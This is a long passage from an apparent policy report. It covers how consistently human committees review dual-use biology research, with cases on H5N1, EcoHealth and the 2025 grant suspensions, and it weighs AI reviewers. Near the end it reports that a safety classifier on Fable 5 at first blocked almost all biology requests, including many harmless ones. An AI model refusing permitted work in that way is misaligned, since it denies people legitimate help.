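The experts also disagreed about which safeguards to recommend. Two experts picked at random made the same choice on about 60 per cent of the eight safeguards, which is close to what chance would produce. An expert recommended 2.43 of the eight on average, or about 30 per cent. Two people who each chose 30 per cent at random would agree on about 58 per cent, mostly on safeguards that neither chose. The experts agreed most often (81 per cent) about modifying or stopping a project, which few of them recommended. They agreed 53 per cent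 of the time on the six milder safeguards.

Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring. Participants had four options for each safeguard, and the researchers merged them into two. An expert who thought the team "could consider" more training therefore counts as disagreeing with one who thought the team should "seriously consider" it, though their views are close. The merging also hides real differences, such as between an expert who thought the team should seriously consider a safeguard and one who would not let the team continue without it.

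The official questions did not seem to help much either. Students rated each project's risk once after reading about it and again after answering the questions, and their average rating hardly changed. Individual students may have changed their ratings in opposite directions, and the experts rated only once. Still, a university that hopes a longer form will make its reviewers more consistent should probably test the form first.

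Reviewers would probably disagree less in ordinary review. The projects were borderline by design, and iGEM's rules exclude work with the most dangerous pathogens, so no project was alarming enough for everyone to agree on. None was plainly harmless either, although the authors believe that most synthetic biology has little or no dual-use potential. Reviewers also could not question the applicants, as a real committee could, and several complained that they lacked the information to judge.

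Nobody knows the right answers for these four projects. The expert who gave the highest score may have been the only one to notice a danger, or the only one to misread the packet. The study can therefore measure the experts' consistency but not their accuracy, so it doesn't show that experts judge badly.

### From individual opinions to a panel of five

An institutional review entity (IRE) reviews dual-use research and must have at least five members, under both the 2026 rules and the earlier ones. Greene and colleagues used their results to estimate how often a five-member panel would lack a view that a fair number of experts hold.

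Two of the eight experts who answered the question about "Insect vectors" endorsed stopping the project. Suppose that the same share of all qualified reviewers would do so, and that a university picks five of them at random. The chance that none of the five would stop the project is then (6/8)^5, or about 24 per cent. For "Psilocybin", which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is (7/8)^5, or about 51 per cent. All the experts would have let the other two projects continue.

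The same figures give an estimate of how often two universities would differ. In the first case, there is about a 36 per cent chance (2 × 0.24 × 0.76) that exactly one of their two panels has a member who would stop the project.

This figure describes who is on the panels, and it would describe their verdicts only if any single member could block a project. Under majority voting, with members who never changed their minds, three of the five would have to want to stop it. That would happen much less often:

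| | If 2 in 8 experts would stop the project | If 1 in 8 would |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of five has no would-be stopper | 24% | 51% |
| One of two panels has a would-be stopper and the other has none | 36% | 50% |
| A majority of a panel would stop the project | 10% | 2% |
| Two panels reach different majority verdicts | 19% | 3% |

A panel member who wants to stop a project can matter even when outvoted, because they may persuade the others to add safeguards. But these percentages are based on very few people. With a sample of eight, the true share of experts who would stop "Insect vectors" could plausibly be from about 3 to 65 per cent. If it were 3 per cent, the chance of a panel with no member who would stop the project would be 85 per cent; if it were 65 per cent, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. Some of the experts counted as wanting to stop a project may have meant only that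 the team should seriously consider stopping.

The calculation leaves out discussion, which could push the results either way. Greene and colleagues expect groups to vary less than individuals because members can pool what they know. One member might understand how often such projects succeed, and another what a malicious person could do with the findings. They also warn that a group whose members already agree tends to become more confident as it talks. They mention anecdotal reports that IREs approve nearly all projects, which would be consistent with this effect but also with most projects being fine.

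In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers for 25 applications. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer together than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two people who found the same faults could give different scores. However, all the applications had eventually won funding, and reviewers can agree less easily on how to rank good applications than on which applications are good or bad.

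An earlier paper by the same group, *"Your comments are meaner than your score"* (2017), compared four panels that discussed the same pool of applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels. If dual-use review works the same way, each university's committee could become confident and united while the differences between universities grew. Judging merit is different from judging risk, so this is only a reason to test real committees. It does suggest that agreement within a committee is poor evidence that another committee would agree with it.

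Greene and colleagues recommend that committee members think in private and then each state a full opinion before discussion starts. This would make it harder for a senior or confident member to steer the rest. It would cost almost nothing and wouldn't require AI.

### Two bird-flu papers

The best-known American case of reviewers changing their advice on dual-use research concerns two studies of H5N1 bird flu, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and the other by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. Both studies described altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked its outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether journals should publish the studies. The scientists had already done the experiments, so the board was judging the danger of releasing information,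 which is only part of what a committee considers before work begins.

In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended withholding key details of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's H5N1 papers, in case someone used them to create and release a dangerous virus. The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, after the scientists had supplied more data and revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's with some further revisions, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

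The board said in a statement quoted by MDedge that it reversed its decision because "additional information changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". The revised papers did not appear to contain anything that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. Fouchier had also told an open meeting in February that the altered virus spread less easily and caused less severe disease than early press reports had suggested. On the benefit side, the board cited new evidence that knowing about specific mutations could improve international surveillance. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the board did not say what this evidence was, so outsiders could not judge how much it should have counted.

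Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, gave a different explanation. He wrote to NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", and that the resulting picture of risks and benefits was one-sided (CIDRAP, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*). Amy Patterson, the NIH official he wrote to, denied that the agenda was meant to produce a particular result. She also said Osterholm had misunderstood the task, because the board was reviewing new versions of the papers rather than reconsidering its earlier advice (CIDRAP, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

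Patterson's point weakens the case as proof that human review is inconsistent. Reviewers are inconsistent when they judge similar proposals differently, and these papers had changed between December and March. A good AI reviewer should also change its advice when it gets new information. Such information could explain most of the shift between the two votes, especially the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper, but we can't tell from the published record how much the choice of speakers contributed.

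New information explains the 12–6 split much less well. All 18 members considered the same revised paper at the same meeting, and six still opposed publication. Some may have known more virology than others, or made different guesses about who might misuse the results. Others may have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether it was worth accepting. The board's statement combined a prediction about misuse with the principle that countries must share information freely to prepare for pandemics together. Members could have accepted the prediction and given less weight to the principle.

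### Unequal committees and unclear rules

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) also differ in staff support. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, found that 57 per cent of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting their IBC, compared with 86 per cent for animal research committees and 85 per cent for institutional review boards. Most respondents said their IBC reviewed biological hazards beyond those that NIH's guidelines required. One university's committee could therefore review a project that another's would not, even if both followed the federal rules.

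The survey measured staffing and scope and did not compare decisions. A committee with no full-time support may still judge well if it has few projects or a strong biosafety office to support it. But the differences in staffing could lead committees with equally good judgement to different decisions, because one has someone to follow up on missing details and another does not.

Even well-staffed committees have to interpret the rules, and biosafety staff were complaining about unclear wording before the 2026 policy existed. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the policy that the government had issued that May. Participants asked what "directly", "reasonably" and "highly transmissible" meant. One feared that two institutions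 would reach different conclusions under the same rules. Another said that researchers at their university changed the host range of fairly low-risk organisms "all the time", and that reviewing each case would take a lot of work.

The organisers invited people through professional networks, so the workshop may have attracted those with the strongest complaints. Participants wanted more than tighter definitions, because they knew that a strict list would miss any danger not on it. Many asked for worked examples from real cases, and one suggested using intelligence analysts' terms of high, medium and low confidence.

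Critics have made the same complaint about each new policy since then. Several experts called the wording of the May 2025 executive order, under which NIH suspended some projects, vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that the 2026 policy's line between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and potential DGOF research was "ambiguous as written". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, told a reporter that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ.

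ASM represents scientists whose work the U.S. Government policy restricts, so it has a reason to object, but the policy's text supports its complaint. The policy leaves "substantial risk" undefined and is imprecise about its lower threshold. It explains "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, but its definition of potential DGOF research says "could potentially result in", so readers have to assume that the same threshold applies. The policy also sets no level of likelihood for the second condition, that the work "could result in" significant harm to society.

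Suppose two universities agree about the biology of the fourth experiment in the bird-vaccine project, and both put the chance of making the virus more resistant to the vaccine at 5 per cent. One considers that chance non-trivial and sends the project for federal review. The other considers the outcome highly unlikely, and its investigator attests that there is no concern. The second university may be right, but it faces penalties if officials disagree, and ASM complains that the penalties are high for such broad definitions. A cautious university might respond by flagging nearly everything.

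To reduce disagreement among reviewers, the policy requires agencies to issue guidance that defines review standards, and the White House science office may check a sample of studies to see whether agencies apply the policy consistently. A single independent third-party review body (ITPRB) should also make decisions more uniform at the federal stage. But investigators and universities first decide which proposals to flag, and hundreds of institutions could interpret the definition differently. The random audit of negative attestations would catch only some of these differences. Good examples in the guidance would help both human and AI reviewers, and might improve consistency more than adding a new reviewer of either kind.

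### Facts and acceptable risk

In the bird-vaccine case, two reviewers might disagree about a fact, with one putting the chance of resistance at 2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. They could search the literature, question the investigator or look at how similar experiments had turned out. Even if they then agreed on 5 per cent, they might still disagree about whether a better vaccine justified a 5 per cent chance of harming the poultry trade. A vague definition mixes the two kinds of disagreement, because a reviewer who tolerates little risk will tend to call a small chance "non-trivial".

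The iGEM study doesn't show how much of its disagreement was of each kind, because participants answered its main question with one score that combined how likely misuse was with how bad it would be. Greene and colleagues offer some clues, though. Students rated "Psilocybin" at 3.5 on average and experts at 1.8, perhaps because the groups had different ideas about whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use. A sentence in the instructions could resolve that difference. Experts may also have given lower ratings overall because they had seen promising projects fail more often. If so, giving both groups success rates for such projects might bring their ratings closer, although a failed project can still spread a dangerous idea.

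If every university used the same AI reviewer with the same instructions, it could remove much of the factual disagreement, because each committee could start from the same literature, record of past projects and probability estimates. A small college's committee would no longer depend on whether one of its five members happened to know the virus. Greene and colleagues suggest putting this background information on the assessment form, which would be cheaper, but a form can't search for evidence about a particular experiment.

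A shared estimate is useful only if it is roughly accurate. There may be good data on how often a particular change to a virus weakens a vaccine, but there is very little on whether somebody will misuse a published method ten years from now. On that question, an AI system might replace eighteen different guesses with one. The committees would then look more consistent, but they would no longer see the wide disagreement among experts, which is useful evidence that nobody really knows the answer.

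Disagreement about acceptable risk is different, because an AI reviewer shared by all universities could hide it but not resolve it. The system would need a threshold for acceptable risk, which its operators might write into its instructions or it might learn in training. Every university would then get the same verdict on the same proposal. But the farmers who wanted the vaccine and the neighbours who feared the laboratory would disagree as much as before, and the threshold would favour one side.

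There is still a good argument for a single threshold. Greene and colleagues point out that the misuse of a result could harm people anywhere, wherever the work took place. If universities apply different standards, they can't all match the level of risk that the public would accept. Greene and colleagues suggest a possible model from nuclear safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes a very low level of risk that practically everyone would accept, then requires whatever precautions bring the danger below it. They admit that this would be harder in biology, because a reactor accident is relatively contained in time and place, while misuse depends on how a technology spreads and what hostile people decide to do with it. Somebody would also have to choose the level, which depends more on who has the authority to set it than on how well anyone can predict the risk.

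Committees could at least find out whether their members disagree about the odds of harm or about how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues want assessment forms to require reviewers to write down what could be harmed and how. A committee could also ask each member to estimate the odds of that harm and say how much risk they would accept. If two members saw the same evidence and gave the same odds but still wanted different verdicts, the chair would know that another literature search was unlikely to help.

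Greene and colleagues note that when a safeguard is cheap, a committee can adopt it without agreeing on how large the risk is. If the bird-vaccine team could get the same answer from a strain that cannot reproduce, at little extra cost, reviewers would not need to decide whether 5 per cent was too much.

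## Conflicts of interest, secrecy and political pressure in human review

Reviewers can also disagree because some of them stand to gain or lose from the decision. Critics call this capture, meaning that reviewers favour the interests of those they oversee, fund or answer to. Capture is hard to prove because outsiders can sometimes obtain the decision and the paperwork, but they hardly ever learn the motive. A committee that approves a risky project may want to protect its university's income, but it may also have misread the science, or it may have been right to approve the project.

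### Reviewers with a stake in the grant

A university appoints the members of its IBC, which reviews projects that bring the university money. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of US biosafety policy, calls this an "inherent, built-in conflict of interest" in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Yet he has served on Rutgers's IBC for 20 years and says it functions well. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, responds that universities have good reason to avoid a weak committee, which can get them into trouble, and that weak programmes are rare.

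Institutions have reasons both to win grants and to prevent accidents, but a grant arrives this year, while an accident is unlikely and may happen after everyone involved has moved on. A committee that thinks mostly about the coming year would lean toward approval, even if nobody on it meant to do wrong.

Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who joined Virginia Tech's IBC in 2007, described this pressure to Undark. Soon after he joined, NIH found that the committee wasn't working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Researchers had got used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Adelman later chaired the committee while seeking tenure, which depends on the approval of senior colleagues, and sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. Some of these conversations became confrontational. He still concluded that an IBC can be effective if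 it has a committed chair and strong support from the university. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a committee could be captured without anyone being paid.

Members from outside the university are supposed to make review more impartial. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) surveyed 261 IBC chairs, and about 70 per cent said outside members helped keep the review of colleagues' proposals impartial. But outside and inside members alike came mostly from genetic engineering. GAO also found that committees generally followed NIH's guidelines, though it relied heavily on the chairs' own accounts. More than thirty years later, Undark found that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Their expertise can be useful. At Columbia University, a community member with clinical research experience questioned whether a laboratory had adequate procedures for keeping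 two coronaviruses apart. But such members may also share their profession's view of which risks are worth taking.

Some institutions pay a company to review their research. By 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs between them, and one charged about $6,000 a year. Critics worry that a company known for rejecting proposals would lose clients. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, one of these companies, replied that its pay doesn't depend on the committee's decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation. Neither side offered approval rates, which would be a first check on whether company-run committees approve more proposals than others.

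NIH both funds and oversees research, which creates a similar conflict on a larger scale. In 1976 David Clem, a city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to letting "one agency with a vested interest" fund, encourage and regulate the same work. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency's mission is to fund research responsibly and that oversight is part of this. She also said that NIH doesn't audit IBCs because that "isn't really our role as a funder". Her explanation supports Clem's objection, since NIH's job as a funder had limited what it did as an overseer.

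### Missing minutes

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 IBCs asking for the minutes of their last two meetings. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, Field's 2005 investigation for the Chronicle of Higher Education, reported that about four in five universities replied, but only two-thirds of the public universities and 57 per cent of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing research.

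Tulane University, which was developing vaccines against anthrax and plague, had no minutes because its committee had worked by telephone and email. Rockefeller University said that its committee had reviewed 161 research plans in four and a half years, but provided only one set of minutes. The University of Hawaii at Manoa sent minutes of two meetings, but its biosafety officer later admitted writing them from memory for Hammond.

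Hammond's account needs some caution. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University's committee had not met in about ten years, "or maybe ever", and had no record of a meeting. According to Field, Utah State sent minutes from February 2004 and a list of projects its committee had approved between 1998 and 2003. Both accounts could be partly right, because the only minutes are from the month after the fax and a committee can approve projects without meeting.

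NIH and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood the broadly written guidelines. NIH sent out clearer instructions, and Tulane and Rockefeller said that their committees then began meeting in person. Hammond thought NIH's response was too gentle. The NIH office responsible had cut off funding only once in about 30 years.

These findings show that many committees kept poor records and that some did not meet, but they don't show that the committees approved anything dangerous. Rockefeller's members may have read all 161 plans carefully and voted by email, but nobody outside could check. Other surveys, of hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010, found problems with the reviewing itself. Among the IBCs that answered, many did not train their members or approved some research without the full committee, contrary to NIH's requirements. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no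 formal process to make sure that the relevant experiments reached an IBC.

In October 2021, Undark asked eight New York institutions for minutes of their biosafety committee meetings. Six weeks later, none had supplied any. Four eventually did, and invited Undark's reporter to meetings. At the three meetings the reporter watched, members briskly discussed real safety questions, so a secretive committee can still take its work seriously.

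Committees have reasons for secrecy besides hiding poor work. Virologists have received threats, activist groups oppose some genetic research, and publishing a laboratory's location can help a thief. Boston University, whose laboratories handle Ebola, still decided to post all its minutes after a long dispute with residents. A city committee must also approve the university's high-containment research. A university official doubted that the local rules necessarily made anyone safer, while a city official said that more frequent inspections gave assurance that federal oversight alone could not.

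NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings since June 2025, so outsiders no longer have to request them by fax. Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* page has records of four meetings between July 2025 and January 2026, though the university reserves the right to redact them. Anyone can now see whether a committee meets and what it approves, but the minutes would not show that a junior member had an objection and kept quiet.

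### NIH and the Wuhan coronavirus grant

The best-documented charge against a funder concerns a 2016 decision by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in research on potential pandemic pathogens. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had a five-year, $3.1 million grant to study bat coronaviruses with partners that included the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The way NIAID reached its decision is relevant here whatever the origin of COVID-19.

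On 28 May 2016 NIH wrote to EcoHealth that its latest progress report described work that might fall under the government's pause on funding certain gain-of-function research (NIH, 2016). Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's head, wrote back on 8 June that the planned hybrid viruses fell outside the pause and were unlikely to be more harmful. He also proposed that the team would stop and tell NIAID if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as its parent virus. On 7 July NIAID wrote that it accepted his argument, and it put a very similar rule into the grant.

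Sources other than a campaign group also document this sequence. All three letters appear in the timeline of HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the health department's internal watchdog. The exhibits listed in the House Oversight Committee's *Auchincloss Transcript* (2024) include letters with the same dates. The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) described the exchange from notes taken by congressional staff.

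U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* later made the discussion inside NIH public. The group is an advocacy organisation that sued under freedom of information law to get the emails, and its article is openly critical of NIH. In the emails it quotes, a NIAID official agreed that part of the work was "technically not covered by the pause" and thought Daszak had the right stopping rules in place. Several colleagues replied in a line or less that they had no concerns.

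One of them, Irene Glowinski, then had second thoughts and asked whether American money was going to China and whether the Wuhan laboratory needed approval for work at its safety level. Another official wondered whether a gene from the SARS virus brought the work under the programme for specified dangerous agents, then decided that a single gene "should be OK". According to U.S. Right to Know, nobody checked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run that programme.

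In 2018 the researchers tested the hybrids in mice with some human genes. According to The Intercept, one hybrid reached levels about 10,000 times as high as its parent's. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. Daszak answered that the team had described the experiment in its April 2018 progress report and heard no objection, that the test measured genetic material rather than live virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Virologists who spoke to The Intercept rejected the last two points. NIAID also monitored the work poorly. It did not follow up on a missing progress report for nearly two years, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that NIAID had clearly defined what "immediate" notification required.

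Critics see regulatory capture in this. Ebright compared the arrangement to a teacher letting pupils write and grade their own homework, and has called the reading of the pause a "deliberate misrepresentation". NIH's stated reasons were scientific. Its officials told auditors for GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that nobody had shown these bat viruses to infect humans and that they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. NIH described the stopping rule as an extra precaution. Jeffery Taubenberger, NIAID's acting director in 2025, said that well-informed people could disagree about such decisions in general.

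The emails and letters are better evidence that NIAID's review was light than that NIAID favoured EcoHealth. NIAID's own staff raised the concern and warned that they would withhold the next round of money until EcoHealth answered, which a thoroughly captured funder would not do. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor who criticised the decision, thought that the reviewers lacked the scientific background to question Daszak's claims. If he was right, the problem was expertise, and reviewers who were more independent but had the same gaps could have made the same mistake.

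Other evidence fits capture somewhat better. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, noticed that EcoHealth had justified the grant by arguing that such viruses might cause a pandemic, but had then argued that they were too harmless for the pause to cover. A reviewer with no stake in the grant might have questioned the inconsistency. NIAID later instructed staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project for further review. In July 2018 NIAID reconsidered the grant under new rules and again did not refer it to the health department. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction, but said it lacked the expertise to judge the scientific decision.

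The health department suspended funding to the grantee, EcoHealth, in 2024 and barred it and Daszak from federal money for at least five years in 2025, according to U.S. Right to Know. These penalties concerned how EcoHealth had monitored and reported the work, and did not settle whether NIAID should have let it start.

### Four projects under the 2017 framework

New rules in 2017 created a second review inside the health department, by a group from outside the institute that wanted to fund the work. The review covered research that an agency "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. But the group could examine a project only if the funding agency referred it, so NIAID still controlled most of what the group saw.

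By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three proposals, all from NIAID, according to GAO. Two were projects that had started in 2013 and stopped during the funding pause. A fourth referral followed in 2024, and the work did not receive funding, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the office that coordinated the reviews. ASPR does not publish the details of unfunded proposals.

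NIAID made only four referrals, while NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year with agents on the dual-use list. Most of those probably had nothing to do with enhancing a pandemic pathogen, and the framework excluded natural viruses, surveillance and vaccine production. Some applicants may also have changed course before referral, since NIAID's procedures let them modify or remove the work that would have triggered it. The low count could therefore mean that the framework was narrow, that it discouraged risky proposals, or that NIAID referred too few. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many cases NIAID considered but did not refer.

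GAO's 2023 conclusions were more limited than the critics' charge. Auditors compared the framework with GAO's five requirements for good oversight and found shortcomings in two, the ability to perform reviews and transparency. They did not fault its independence. The first problem was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean more likely than not, and others certain. Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH officials called the criteria well defined.

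The department also kept the reviewers' qualifications secret, so GAO's auditors could not assess whether the group had enough technical knowledge. It did not explain how the reviewers applied the criteria either. Officials said that staff had received threats over their perceived links to gain-of-function research, and that publishing details of a review could expose applicants' intellectual property. GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary but thought the department could describe the group's expertise without naming anyone. The department had still not carried out these recommendations by December 2025.

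In January 2026 GAO added that the department's agencies gave the White House more information about their risk reviews than they gave the public. Officials at two of the agencies supported sharing more, with suggestions such as the number of proposals rejected because of risk. That figure would not prove capture either, but an agency that had never rejected a proposal for that reason would need to explain why.

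### The suspended awards of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. NIH's leadership asked NIAID to identify projects that might fall under the order's definition. NIAID's staff made a list, then removed the projects they judged did not meet it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, then told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

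Neither side disputes much of this. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of their own. NIH argued that Memoli's correction brought the agency into line with the order and that the final decision on each project would come later, under the new policy.

Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, opposed the result "in the strongest possible terms". It reported more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also cited news reports that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade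 the immune system, and some tried to weaken it. The group argued that this work posed little danger compared with a disease that killed 1.3 million people in a year.

In a July 2025 letter, ASM and its co-signatories similarly argued that the paused work already received close scrutiny and that NIH was ignoring the expertise it had. Both organisations represent people the pause harmed, so they had reason to object, but that doesn't make their description of the projects wrong.

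NIH's argument has some force. A pause is easier to reverse than an accident, and it makes sense to start with a broad selection if careful sorting will follow. Leaders who remembered 2016 might also hesitate to let NIAID decide which of its own grants were dangerous.

NIH's own rules seem to have required some judgement before a project stopped. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ordered the suspension of projects "meeting the definition", which covered only research that could have significant consequences for society, so somebody had to decide whether a tuberculosis study qualified. NIH also said that it would accept no requests for exceptions for work it deemed to meet the definition, so investigators had little chance to get a mistake corrected. The new policy came out only a year later, and the body that is to review such projects does not seem to exist yet.

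The number of projects that came under restriction has varied greatly with the definition and with who applied it:

| Rule | Who picked out the projects | NIH projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | NIH | 21 |
| 2017 framework | NIAID, for all the projects referred by September 2022 | 4 in total |
| 2025 executive order | NIAID staff, then NIH's leadership | More than 40 suspended, with 172 more flagged |

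The definitions differ too much for the table to show which group judged best. It does suggest that the number of projects a reviewer flags is weak evidence for or against capture without an independent judgment of which ones should have been flagged.

One can only infer whether politics drove the choice of projects. The order came from the White House, and NIH's leadership overrode specialists to follow it. Staff also had wider reasons to worry. Scientific American reported that the removal of three senior career scientists from their posts was highly unusual for NIH and made some scientists fear growing political influence. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Ginexi (2026) counted at least 5,468 NIH grants that the government had terminated or suspended by April 2026, with infectious disease and vaccine research among the fields hit hardest. Ginexi also opposed a proposed rule that would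 let political appointees end a grant at any time without cause. None of this proves that anyone paused a particular tuberculosis study for political reasons, but it suggests that a reviewer who wanted to call a project safe might have been afraid to.

### How much the 2026 policy fixes

The 2026 policy deals most directly with the funder's control over referrals. The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) can audit negative attestations at random, which the departmental group of 2017 could not do. Outside reviewers might therefore see a project like EcoHealth's even if both the university and the funder wanted to keep it from them.

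The ITPRB will also be further removed from the funders. A federally funded research and development centre will administer it to preserve its independence, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the health department's page on the new system. The government funds such a centre, but an outside body, often a university or a non-profit company, runs it. Reviewers there would not depend on NIAID for promotion, but the centre would still need federal money. The government has not yet said which centre it will be or who could end its contract. ASPR plans to publish information about the reviews.

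The policy's ban on conflicts of interest would keep the bird-vaccine team's collaborators off the university's institutional review entity (IRE). But the remaining members could all work for the university, which receives the grant, so the university's own interest would remain.

The IRE also prepares its first risk-benefit analysis with the investigator. This makes sense because the investigator knows the experiment best, but it resembles what happened in 2016, when the applicant supplied both the argument that the work was safe and the rule for stopping it. Suppose the bird-vaccine team proposes to stop if the altered virus becomes twice as resistant to the vaccine. If nobody on the IRE has worked out a limit independently, its members may accept the team's figure because it is the only one they have. One member could write a separate assessment before talking to the team.

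Political pressure could still affect funding decisions because the ITPRB only advises. An agency's leaders could fund a project it warned against or refuse one it supported. Publishing the ITPRB's advice would make either choice more awkward for them.

### What would change with an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer in Adelman's position at Virginia Tech could have rated a senior professor's plan inadequate without risking anything. It might also help a junior chair, who could cite its assessment instead of objecting alone.

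An applicant's reassurances might also have less effect on an AI system. According to U.S. Right to Know, Daszak's 2016 letter cited a recent study without mentioning its conclusion that this group of viruses could directly infect people. A system that looked up every reference could have shown the committee that conclusion, along with Bloom's point that the grant's justification conflicted with its safety argument. It would still have relied on EcoHealth for information about the laboratory in Wuhan, as the human reviewers did.

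The university's financial interest would still affect its choice of system. A university that could pick its own AI reviewer might try several on old proposals and buy the one that raised the fewest objections, and a company that wanted to keep its customers would have a reason to sell a lenient one. Commercial IBCs raise the same worry, but a single lenient AI product could serve hundreds of universities.

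A funder could avoid that by choosing one system for everyone, but the funder has interests too. If NIAID had written the instructions in 2017, it could have told the system to read "reasonably anticipated" as "almost certain", and hardly any of its grants would have gone to the department. An outside agency with no research budget would have less reason to do this, though it would still answer to politicians.

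AI review could make political pressure easier to apply. The 2025 dispute was largely about whether to list only projects that met a definition or also those that might meet it. To get the longer list, Memoli had to overrule specialists, and reporters found out. With an AI reviewer, an official could change a few words in the instructions and have a new list the same day, without anyone's cooperation. An official could shorten the list the same way.

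The change would at least leave evidence. Nobody can recover what NIAID's reviewers were thinking in July 2016, but an operator can store every version of a system's instructions with the date and the name of the person who altered them. Investigators could then run the old and new versions on the same proposals and see which verdicts changed. This would work only if somebody independent made sure the stored record was complete. NIH already required IBCs to keep minutes in 2004, but the biosafety officer in Hawaii wrote two sets from memory that year.

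## How consistent and accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer has no grant of its own to protect, but it would be no better than a biased committee if it were often wrong. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing AI verdicts on real dual-use proposals with those of a qualified panel. The evidence comes from similar tasks, such as screening published papers for dual-use content, checking ethics applications and answering hard questions about virology. All these tests used models older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can do now.

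### From a proposal to a verdict

The operators of an AI reviewer have to turn a policy into written instructions, and turn the model's reply into a decision. For the bird-vaccine proposal, they might work like this:

1. They convert the proposal and its appendices to plain text.
2. They write out the criteria, such as the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, and define what each score means.
3. The model returns a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, with a line or two of evidence from the proposal.
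4. They repeat the run several times and average the scores.
5. They compare the averages with a threshold, and send the proposal to people if any average reaches it.

The repeated runs are needed because a language model usually generates its reply partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness, but some variation often remains.

Suppose three runs score the fourth experiment 2, 3 and 3 for resistance to the vaccine, an average of 2.67. With a threshold of 3 the proposal passes, and with a threshold of 2.5 it goes to a committee. A lower threshold catches more proposals of concern but causes more false alarms. The operators could not work out how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss just by learning more virology.

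Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this choice in a system already in use. The company screens requests to Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with smaller AI systems called classifiers. At launch it blocked almost all biology requests, including many harmless ones, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier now misses more of them.

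### Dual-use content in 52,713 preprints

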